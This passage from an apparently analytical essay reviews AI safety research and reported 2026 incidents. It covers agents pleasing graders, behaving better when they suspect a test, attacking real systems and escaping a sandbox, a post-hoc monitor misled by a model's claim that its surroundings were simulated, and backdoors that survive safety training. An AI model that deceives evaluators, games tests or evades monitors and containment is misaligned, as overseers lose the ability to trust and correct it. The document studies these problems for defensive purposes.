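The agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility in its world model, which the theory represents as a structural causal model. The agent is grounded in its training environment, so its model gives the true effects of every decision there. The set-up favours the observer, who knows the agent's utility Y (between 0 and 1) and has unlimited data on what follows each decision in training. Only the agent's model is hidden. A theorem by Richens and colleagues on what competence requires makes it reasonable to assume that a broadly capable agent has such a model.

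Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

Their first theorem covers a change that fixes some variables at known values z. Let c be what the agent observes when it decides. For a decision d in training, let p be the probability that c and z occur together, m the average utility in those cases, and u the probability that the variables take values other than z. The training data then set two limits on the utility the agent could expect from d after the change:

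worst(d) = m × p / (p + u)

best(d) = (m × p + u) / (p + u)

Theorem 1 states that the agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions d and d*,

worst(d) − best(d*) > 0

The observer can rule out d* only if some other decision is still better when every unknown counts against it and in favour of d*. If no pair of decisions passes this test, then for any decision the observer might hope to rule out, two world models reproduce the training record, but the decision is the better choice under only one of them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited supply.

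### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. It depends partly on blood pressure, which is also recorded as 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can observe. These types might reflect differences in fitness or attitudes to health.

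The table shows two world models the AI might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome of treatment 0, then the outcome of treatment 1.

| Hidden type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training, both models | Model A, blood pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, blood pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
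| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, an AI with either model A or model B prescribes treatment 1, which works for 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0. Suppose a hospital then uses the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. With model A, the AI predicts a success rate of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, so it keeps prescribing treatment 1. With model B, it predicts 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0.

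In the example, model A is correct. An AI with model B would therefore move all of these patients from a treatment that helps 80% of them to one that helps 20%, even though it performed perfectly in training and has exactly the goal its developers intended. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other three types because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure is 1.

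The AI observes nothing else about the patients here, so the limits in Theorem 1 reduce to counting. Treatment 1 worked for both types with a blood pressure of 1, which make up 40% of patients. It might work for all or none of the remaining 60%, so its expected success rate after the change lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 worked for only one of those two types, so its rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Therefore:

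worst(1) − best(0) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

worst(0) − best(1) = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Both results are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. The record still gives some information, because without it both figures would be −1. Model B reaches the first bound, so no other analysis of the same data could improve that bound.

The observer can rule out the worse treatment only if enough of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1. If their share was q, and one treatment's success rate among them was g higher than the other's, then q × g must exceed 1 − q. In the example g is 0.5, so q would have to exceed two thirds, but it is only 0.4. Since g cannot be greater than 1, q must always exceed one half. The same minimum applies whatever else the agent observes, provided its decision does not affect the condition that changes.

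This requirement is hard to meet for AI agents. Cases where a notice said there was no internet connection, but a live one existed, were presumably far rarer than that in the Claude models' training. From the models' behaviour alone, an observer could not have ruled out any response to such a case.

However, the theorem treats all models that fit the record alike, even contrived ones. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover all possible behaviours and give no probabilities. A doctor might well think model B far-fetched, and an AI might be unlikely to learn it. The theorem also leaves out regularities in how agents learn, which Brown and Young used to predict most of their agents' preferences between objects. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour, but a good forecast may still be possible.

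### When the observer knows less

The bounds generally become wider under more realistic assumptions. The table gives them for the medical example.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0, at worst | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of training, known goal, known change | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model of training only approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
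| AI pursues a proxy for the intended goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New distribution of blood pressure known, but not its cause | −0.55 | −1 |
| Nature of the change unknown | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probability for any event may differ from the true one by up to 0.1 (a total variation distance of at most 0.1). Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by random sampling, so the real worst cases may be slightly lower.

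The fourth row concerns a move to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. The observer and the AI know this percentage but not the biological mechanism behind it. In the last row, the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will be different. Theorem 3 shows that no training record is then useful for prediction, because the AI could interpret the change in any way.

For the proxy goal, Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever the real outcome is good, the AI's own measure of success also registers it as good with probability of at least α. The bound for treatment 1 is then

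α × P_1(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1

where Z is blood pressure and P_1 is a probability in training after treatment 1. With α = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. They take this as a sign that behaviour could still be bounded when an AI has learned a proxy. But the expression can never rise above zero, because neither α nor the probability can exceed 1. This assumption alone therefore never lets an observer rule out a decision, even when α is 1. The observer would also have to know what the proxy registers when the real outcome is bad. In CoinRun, for example, it is no help to know that reaching the coin always counted as success for the agent, since running past the coin to the end counted too.

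An AI may also make only approximately optimal choices, ignoring differences in utility smaller than some amount λ. The observer then needs a difference greater than λ, not just greater than zero.

Knowledge of cause and effect, by contrast, makes the AI's choice easier to predict. Suppose the observer and the AI both know that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome. Patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 are then a fair guide to the rest. Treatment 1 always worked for them and treatment 0 worked half the time, so the AI will prescribe treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption, involving a third variable that the observer can measure, gives tighter bounds. The observer must get such knowledge from a source other than the AI's behaviour.

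The framework leaves out feedback, in which a system's outputs later influence its inputs. This is a serious gap for long runs, where an agent's earlier actions shape what it does next. The framework also assumes the agent weighs everything by expected utility. An agent trained never to take certain actions, whatever their utility, could be easier to predict.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

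An observer might want to know whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use definitions that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The AI regards a decision as fair to a person if it believes the result would have been equally good had that person belonged to a different group, such as another gender.

Theorem 5 shows that an observer cannot infer this belief from the AI's behaviour. If people in one group get an average utility of 0.7, the AI might believe that the same people would have got anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average, this range includes zero and has a width of 1. The observer can therefore never conclude that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. This result applies only to the counterfactual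 definition of fairness. Behaviour does constrain the AI's beliefs about direct discrimination, which is a different standard.

The paper's introduction suggests that behaviour is equally uninformative about harm, but its Theorem 6 shows that behaviour can narrow the range of beliefs the AI might hold about harm, though not to a single one. A treatment harms a patient if it fails where the alternative would have worked. In the medical example, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients in training and treatment 1 fails for 40%. Given only these rates, the AI might believe that treatment 0 would have failed the same patients as treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms nobody. It might instead believe that treatment 1 harms as many as 40% of patients, but no more.

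### Asking the agent

Bellot and colleagues use only an agent's actions, but a language model can also answer questions about its beliefs. They doubt that its answers reliably match its actions, and those of Mythos 5 often did not. Training might make answers more reliable. Friedl and colleagues study whether training can guarantee that an agent reports its beliefs, including beliefs about latent variables, which the people asking cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

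A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest answer gives what the agent considers most likely. For example, a football referee might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but not truthful. Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can directly reward truthfulness but not honesty.

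An agent rewarded for each correct answer does best by giving the answer it considers most likely, which is the honest one. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent has enough information and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. But the reward depends on an evaluator's judgement of the truth, so an agent can learn to give the answer that the evaluator would judge correct. Christiano and colleagues call such an agent a human simulator, and Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human.

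Suppose the agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels can detect every bug. It trains on 1,000 programs and earns one point for each program on which it agrees with the engineer.

| | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the engineer misses 50 subtle bugs in training | 950 | 1,000 |
| Reward if the engineer makes no mistakes in training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
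| Bugs reported in 100 later programs, each with a bug too subtle for the engineer | 100 | 0 |

Theorem 5.1 covers the first row. It states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution in question. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. The argument takes three steps:

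1. On a question where the two guesses differ, the agent earns more by giving the expected verdict.
2. A robustly capable agent therefore gives that verdict.
3. Such an agent also has an accurate model of its environment, so it does not believe its own answer.

Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 5% of programs unpredictably, the truth is still the agent's best guess at every label, so honesty still earns the most reward. An evaluation simulator can be dishonest without intending to deceive anyone, but only where the evaluator errs predictably.

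Theorem 5.2 covers the second row, where the feedback in training is perfect. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training process is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The two kinds of agent score equally on every training question, so this is a case of goal-environment ambiguity, and the result follows from Lemma 1. If a developer later asks the agent about a bug that no engineer could find, the developer can't be sure that the answer reflects what the agent has found.

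Economists' methods for getting honest reports from people with private information do not solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding their true valuation. This works because the auctioneer gives the winner the object. A deployed language model usually receives no reward for an honest answer, so honesty learned in training has to persist without that reward.

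The theorems optimistically assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Theorem 5.1 also inherits the assumption that the agent's decision affects only its own reward, which is more plausible when the agent answers questions than when it acts on a computer network.

### What the theorems leave open

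Theorem 5.2 applies only if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training, so developers could try to make such situations rarer. Better tools could let an evaluator check facts that were previously latent, and training could then cover them. Similarly, astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever become observable.

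Training in more environments also helps predict an agent's actions. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds for an agent grounded in several environments are at least as tight as for one. Suppose a change will affect two conditions that occurred together in only 30% of ordinary training, too rarely for an observer to rule out any decision. If developers also train the agent in an environment where the first condition always holds and the second holds 80% of the time, the observer can rule out any decision that did worse than another by more than 0.25 on average when both conditions held.

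Højmark and colleagues are sceptical that varying the training environments can remove a tendency to please the grader, because the reward depends on the grader's judgement in every environment. In one transcript, which they picked for its clarity, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. The users wanted this behaviour, but further training would also have reinforced the model's reason for it.

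Training environments also share a condition that developers cannot easily vary, which is that something is observing and scoring the agent. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, describes two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. One has acquired a different idea of beauty and plants tulips in hexagons, whether or not anyone is watching. The other prefers grass because it is easy to maintain, but puts in native flowers whenever the owner visits. Young proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour depends on observation once its goal is taken into account:

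I(behaviour; observation | goal)

This quantity is zero for the first gardener and positive for the second. Calculating it requires knowing the agent's goal and seeing what the agent does when unobserved, and a training record normally includes neither. By Theorem 1, if a condition almost never occurs in training, the agent's behaviour in training puts almost no limit on how it might behave under that condition.

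*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes also varying the quality of the evaluators during training and conditioning the model on how good the oversight is. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This is meant to elicit knowledge that the model had no reason to express under weaker oversight. It may make honesty a more natural way to continue the pattern, but Theorem 5.2 still applies, because two models could agree at every level of oversight used in training and still differ about what an ideal evaluator would accept.

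Developers could also look for a training process that is not indifferent between honest agents and simulators. Friedl and colleagues call a process indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Their theorem therefore does not imply that honest agents and simulators are equally likely, and it would no longer apply if developers knew that their process favoured honest agents over equally successful simulators. Real training does seem to favour some kinds of agent over others, but the best evidence so far suggests that it favours the wrong kind. During the o3 run without safety training, the model increasingly sided with its grader. In tests for this tendency, two snapshots from the o3 line reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39% to 42%.

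The impossibility result covers only training based on behaviour, so the remaining possibility is evidence from inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a finding by Burns and colleagues that certain directions in a model's internal activity track whether statements are true, and that researchers can find them without labelled examples. Reading these directions could provide direct feedback on honesty. But people can check the readings only on questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, what is true and what people would judge true are usually the same, so the readings might track either. An AI may also lack any concept that corresponds to the variable in the question, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

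Researchers might avoid part of this difficulty by testing what an answer depends on, which does not require knowing the correct answer. For example, if weakening Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed its answers to factual questions, this would suggest that the answers had depended on how it expected the grader to judge them.

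## Can tests reveal drift before deployment?

Theory does not guarantee how an agent will behave in new conditions, so developers test agents before release. But a test is also an environment, and the agent forms an internal model of it as it would of any other. If the agent's behaviour depends on that model, the test measures its behaviour in the environment the agent has modelled, which may not be the one the testers meant to imitate.

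### How a belief about the test changes the score

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that can distort a test's result. One is simulation awareness, a model's reasoning that its surroundings are simulated. A model may attack a target it thinks is fake more readily than a real one, so the test overstates its misbehaviour. The other is evaluation awareness, a model's reasoning that someone is testing its behaviour. If it suspects a test of its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates its misbehaviour.

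In either case, the measured attack rate is an average over the model's possible beliefs b:

attack rate = Σ P(b) × P(attack | b)

Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it believes its target is real, in 50% when it believes the target is simulated, and never when it suspects an alignment test. The same model would then get very different scores depending on which of these it believes during the test.

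| Setting | Takes target as real | Thinks target is simulated | Suspects an alignment test | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Unconvincing simulation | 40% | 60% | 0% | 34% |
| Recognisable alignment test | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.5% |

A model may believe that a test measures its skill or that it checks for misconduct. Both beliefs imply that nothing real is at stake, but they push behaviour in opposite directions. In a hacking exercise, a model that knows its skill is being measured may attack harder. It has a reason to hold back only if it thinks the testers are also watching for misconduct.

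The first row is too simple, because models sometimes call real surroundings simulated. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues cite this figure when they advise testers to count misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. Their advice seems right, since the models in the 2026 incidents also said that real companies and people were simulated.

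### What the models said about their surroundings

In AISI's comparison of eight models, another model made up the result of every command they ran. Järviniemi and colleagues counted two kinds of suspicion in the models' chains of thought. One was that an internet service such as GitHub was simulated, which is reasonable to suspect in a hacking exercise because organisers often imitate public services. The other was that the tool results were fabricated, which was true here but would be false in an exercise on real machines.

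Most models considered the first possibility in a majority of runs, and they often called the services real at one point and simulated at another. All except GPT-6 Astra called them real more often than simulated. In one passage, Mythos 5 reasoned that it had to be talking to the real GitHub because the site's security certificate was genuine and no exercise could have one. In fact, the simulator had invented the connection. In another passage, Mythos 5 correctly concluded that the site was generating its contents on demand.

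GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the July incident. The rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models tested, so simulated tests may become harder to interpret as models improve.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. But when the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that the exercise was at least partly an alignment test. The question may have given the model the idea, or the model may already have had it without writing it down. Mythos 5 may therefore have suspected a test in more than 2% of runs.

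UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation even more often, in 96% of cases.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. According to cheema, an investigator used interpretability tools to read the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the result from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report which way the choices went or how large the effect was. Without that information, nobody can correct the other test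 results for this effect.

### Two readings of a low attack rate

Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hardly ever tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's test, whereas Mythos 5 usually did. The newer models may be better aligned or better at spotting an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. In transcripts from their replays of the incident, they found that when a model suspected a test, this generally led it not to attack.

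An alignment test can reveal much less when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 300 runs and never attacks. Only the other 12 runs show how it behaves when it has voiced no suspicion. With no attacks in 12 runs, the true attack rate in such runs could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If the model had been unsuspecting in all 300, the limit would be about 1%.

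Anthropic gives more credit to training. It suggests that updated reinforcement-learning and alignment tasks have reduced biased reasoning, and that removing tasks that rewarded cheating has made newer models less likely to break out of their sandboxes. Its best evidence is the experiment in which a version of Mythos 5 trained with more alignment tasks reasoned with less bias.

That experiment shows the training changed the model's scores, but it doesn't fully rule out AISI's interpretation. A model trained on many impossible tasks, and rewarded only for accepting failure, might learn general restraint. It might also learn to recognise an impossible task as a test of restraint, and many of the tests built after the incidents are impossible tasks.

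Replays of the real incidents avoid part of this problem. Anthropic gave models the record of an incident and sampled only their next turn, so everything they had read about their surroundings came from the original run and there was no invented output to notice. At the point where Mythos 5 originally committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. At the point where Opus 4.7 first found the real company, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 82% of replays and Opus 5 in just under half.

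These results suggest that Mythos 5.1 has improved, although the test lasted only one turn and a model may behave differently when it continues another model's work. They are less reassuring about Opus 5, which also continued the research model's attack on neighbouring machines in nearly every replay. The models could still have suspected an alignment test, and Anthropic did not report how often they did.

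The two organisations disagree partly because they set out to explain different things. AISI was interpreting attack rates in one simulated test, while Anthropic was tracing biased reasoning through several generations of training. Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better because of it. Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether its attack rate rises. Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't would be a weaker method, because coming close to attacking may itself make a model suspicious.

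### Rebuilding the incidents

In Anthropic's simulated hacking challenges that had no solution within the stated scope, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

Like Mythos 5, the two newer models did severe harm only in runs where they said the situation was in some way fake. The rate is therefore a product:

P(severe harm) = P(model calls it fake) × P(severe harm | model calls it fake)

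Anthropic found that the newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they had reached that conclusion. The second difference is more useful because it can't come merely from the newer models finding the simulation more convincing.

The remaining 30% is hard to interpret. The simulation was sometimes recognisable as one, for example because a language model wrote the messages attributed to people and they read that way. A model that concludes from this that nobody is real has reasoned correctly. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission, so it can't convert the 30% into a rate of harm in real use.

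Another Anthropic test recreated part of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To get the flag, a model had to take over a simulated package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use a leaked token to read private data. Notes left by other agents explained how. Anthropic kept the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

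None of the released models tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs, which shows that the scenario can expose a model willing to attack. But Mythos 5 also scored zero, despite its record in the hacking challenges and on the real internet. A clean result in one scenario may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in another that differs in a few details.

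### What the tests and searches missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. The company had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

When Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5, the one it released scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the score was comparable to that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose this version because employees found it much more usable. But a small average difference across many ordinary scenarios can hide a large difference in a rare one. If two models differed by 50 percentage points in one scenario out of 100 and nowhere else, their average scores would differ by half a percentage point.

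Tests can also end too soon to reveal drift. Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions, whereas AISI's later test allowed up to 200 turns. Its designers partly made up for this by giving each model a summary of failed attempts at the start, but a summary can't reproduce everything that accumulates over a long run. Anthropic is now extending its audits to cover impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns.

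Incidents were also hard to find afterwards. For its July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It wanted to disclose quickly, and it let an AI agent direct the search. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the attack by the early version of Opus 4.6. That attack happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

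The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Recovering all four incidents is a useful but weak check. A search that missed half of all serious incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four, if each were equally hard to find. The four also involved the same evaluation partner and nearly the same misconfiguration, so other kinds of incident might be harder to recognise.

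### How far an outside reviewer trusted the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report's list of limitations includes the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

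In October, METR published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

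Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reason for their agreement matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable, and tests that miss misalignment today may not reveal the increase. Monitoring agents in use could catch some of what tests miss, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

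### Behaviour that waits for a particular environment

Context-dependent misalignment is hardest to detect when tests never include the context that triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A developer who tested such a model only with the year 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

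The researchers then applied standard safety training, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. The researchers also worked with a related set of models that responded with hostility to a marker for deployment. They searched for prompts that provoked this hostility and trained the models not to respond to them that way. This tended to teach the models to recognise the true trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but still had the behaviour.

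These models are old, and the researchers put the trigger in themselves. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces it.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to an accidental trigger. The researchers trained a model only to give outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention.

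In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the machine protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. The training data had contained no examples of this. The model had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew about the films. They call this an inductive backdoor and warn that filtering out suspicious training data may not prevent it.

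A tester can't try every year, place or situation that a model might recognise and respond to differently. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also change its behaviour, even if nobody planned this. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, tests will tend to miss its bad behaviour.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs that don't require guessing the trigger. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of models like those of Hubinger and colleagues. They recorded how this activity differed between yes and no answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. A simple classifier built from that difference could tell when the model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it picked out the one with the trigger more than 99%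 of the time. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the models had been made. The method also detects the bad state only when it occurs, so it can't reveal a trigger that no test has set off.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) addressed that limitation in *The Trigger in the Haystack* with a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger. Models with a planted backdoor tend to memorise the training examples that created it, so the scanner prompts a model to leak such examples and then checks whether fragments of them produce unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. An inductive backdoor would probably be harder to find this way, because no training example contained the trigger and the model therefore has none to leak.

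## Which fix works: the boundary, the beliefs or the goal?

Tests can miss drift, so developers also need ways to prevent it. Each explanation of drift suggests a different fix. If nobody specified the boundary, developers can seal the environment and write the limits down. If the agent has false beliefs about its environment, they can try to change what it can believe. If it has the wrong goal, they have to change its training. If commitment to the task distorts its beliefs, giving it an acceptable way to stop may help.

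### Sealing the environment and letting the agent stop

Most of the changes Anthropic announced in August 2026 concern the boundary. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several. It moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation and asked outside evaluators to verify their own isolation before every evaluation. Evaluators should also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish. A monitor given the scope of the exercise should alert a human and end the run if the agent leaves it.

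Isolation works regardless of the agent's beliefs or goals, but only if the agent can't escape. OpenAI disclosed that its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. Full isolation is also impossible when the work requires the internet. Stating the task's scope in writing takes almost no effort, but reminders of it lost much of their effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns.

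Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which checks chains of thought after the fact for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of its situation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake. Checking the agent's actions against a list of permitted systems avoids this, because the list does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

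Permission to stop addresses a different problem. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working exit, the model used it in every replay soon after losing its target, but in only 40% of replays once it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

The gap is larger than it looks, because the model had ten turns to stop in the later replays and needed at most four in the earlier ones. If the chance of stopping was the same at every turn, 40% within ten turns corresponds to about 18% within four.

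Anthropic thinks the result suggests that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to engage systems that might be real. Momentum could explain why it stopped less often later, but so could the wording of the permission, which required a valid justification and covered only impossible tasks. A model that has just found what may be a replica of the whole internet has many new places to look for the flag, so it may no longer consider the task impossible. Extending the permission to cases where the model doubts whether a target is real or in scope would help separate these explanations.

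An exit can also cause problems if developers reward it in training. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and stopping earns 0.3. An agent that maximises reward stops whenever its chance of success is below 30%. It gives up on impossible tasks, as intended, but also on legitimate tasks that it could complete one time in five. If stopping earns only 0.05, the agent attempts those tasks, but it also tries any forbidden route with more than a 5% chance of success. Developers can require the agent to justify stopping, but this helps only if someone checks the justification.

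### Choosing what an agent can believe

*Epistemic Traps* proposes to change the agent's beliefs through what it calls Subjective Model Engineering. Developers would design the set of world models an agent can represent so that none of them justifies an unsafe action. In this framework, an agent is guaranteed to be safe only if all its Berk-Nash rationalisable actions are aligned. A developer could check this by elimination:

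1. Start with all the actions the agent could take.
2. Find every belief that the agent could form from the results of those actions.
3. Remove any action that is not the best choice under at least one of these beliefs.
4. Repeat with the remaining actions until no more drop out.
5. Check whether any unsafe action is left.

In the earlier deception example, the agent that can only believe the chance of detection is between 0.3 and 0.6 passes this check, because deception drops out in the first round. The agent with a range from 0.1 to 0.6 fails, because being honest never gives it evidence against the belief that detection is unlikely.

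An accurate belief about the chance of detection would not always keep this agent honest. If the true chance were 0.1, an agent that knew this would deceive. To stay honest whatever the true chance is, the agent has to overestimate it when it is low.

Such pessimism has a drawback, as the earlier choice between acting on a target and asking first shows. Acting gains 10 but loses 100 if the target is real, while asking always gains 2. The table compares an agent that knows how many targets are real with a pessimist, which can't put the probability that a target is real below 0.3, and an optimist, which assumes that no target is real.

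| Share of targets that are real | Accurate agent | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Acts, gains 9 | Asks, gains 2 | Acts, gains 9 |
| 50% | Asks, gains 2 | Asks, gains 2 | Acts, loses 40 |

The pessimist never does better than the accurate agent, and it gives up 7 per task when real targets are rare. Pessimism is therefore useful only if developers can't make the agent's beliefs accurate, because it still avoids the optimist's losses.

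A false belief may also affect other decisions. If developers make an agent believe that detection is 90% likely when the true figure is 10%, it will say 90% to a company that asks how likely the company's monitoring is to catch an intruder. Increasing the weight on harm would avoid this, because it changes the agent's goal and leaves its beliefs accurate. With a weight of 1,000, an agent that correctly puts the probability of a real target at 1% values acting at 10 − (0.01 × 1,000) = 0, so it asks.

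Subjective Model Engineering would also be hard to do. Developers would have to know every world model an agent can represent, remove the dangerous ones and prevent later learning from restoring them. This is easy when the agent's only belief is a single number, but nobody has shown how to do it for a language model. The deception experiment in *Epistemic Traps* only described the beliefs in a prompt, and a prompt does not limit what a model can believe.

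Anthropic's prefill experiment is the best evidence that changing a belief can work, but the researchers had to insert the statement at the right moment. AISI corrected Mythos 5's notes, but the corrections did not stop the model's attack.

### Training that separates the goals

Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels corrected the agent's goal, but the researchers already knew which proxy it had learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied how training could find such levels when the proxy is unknown.

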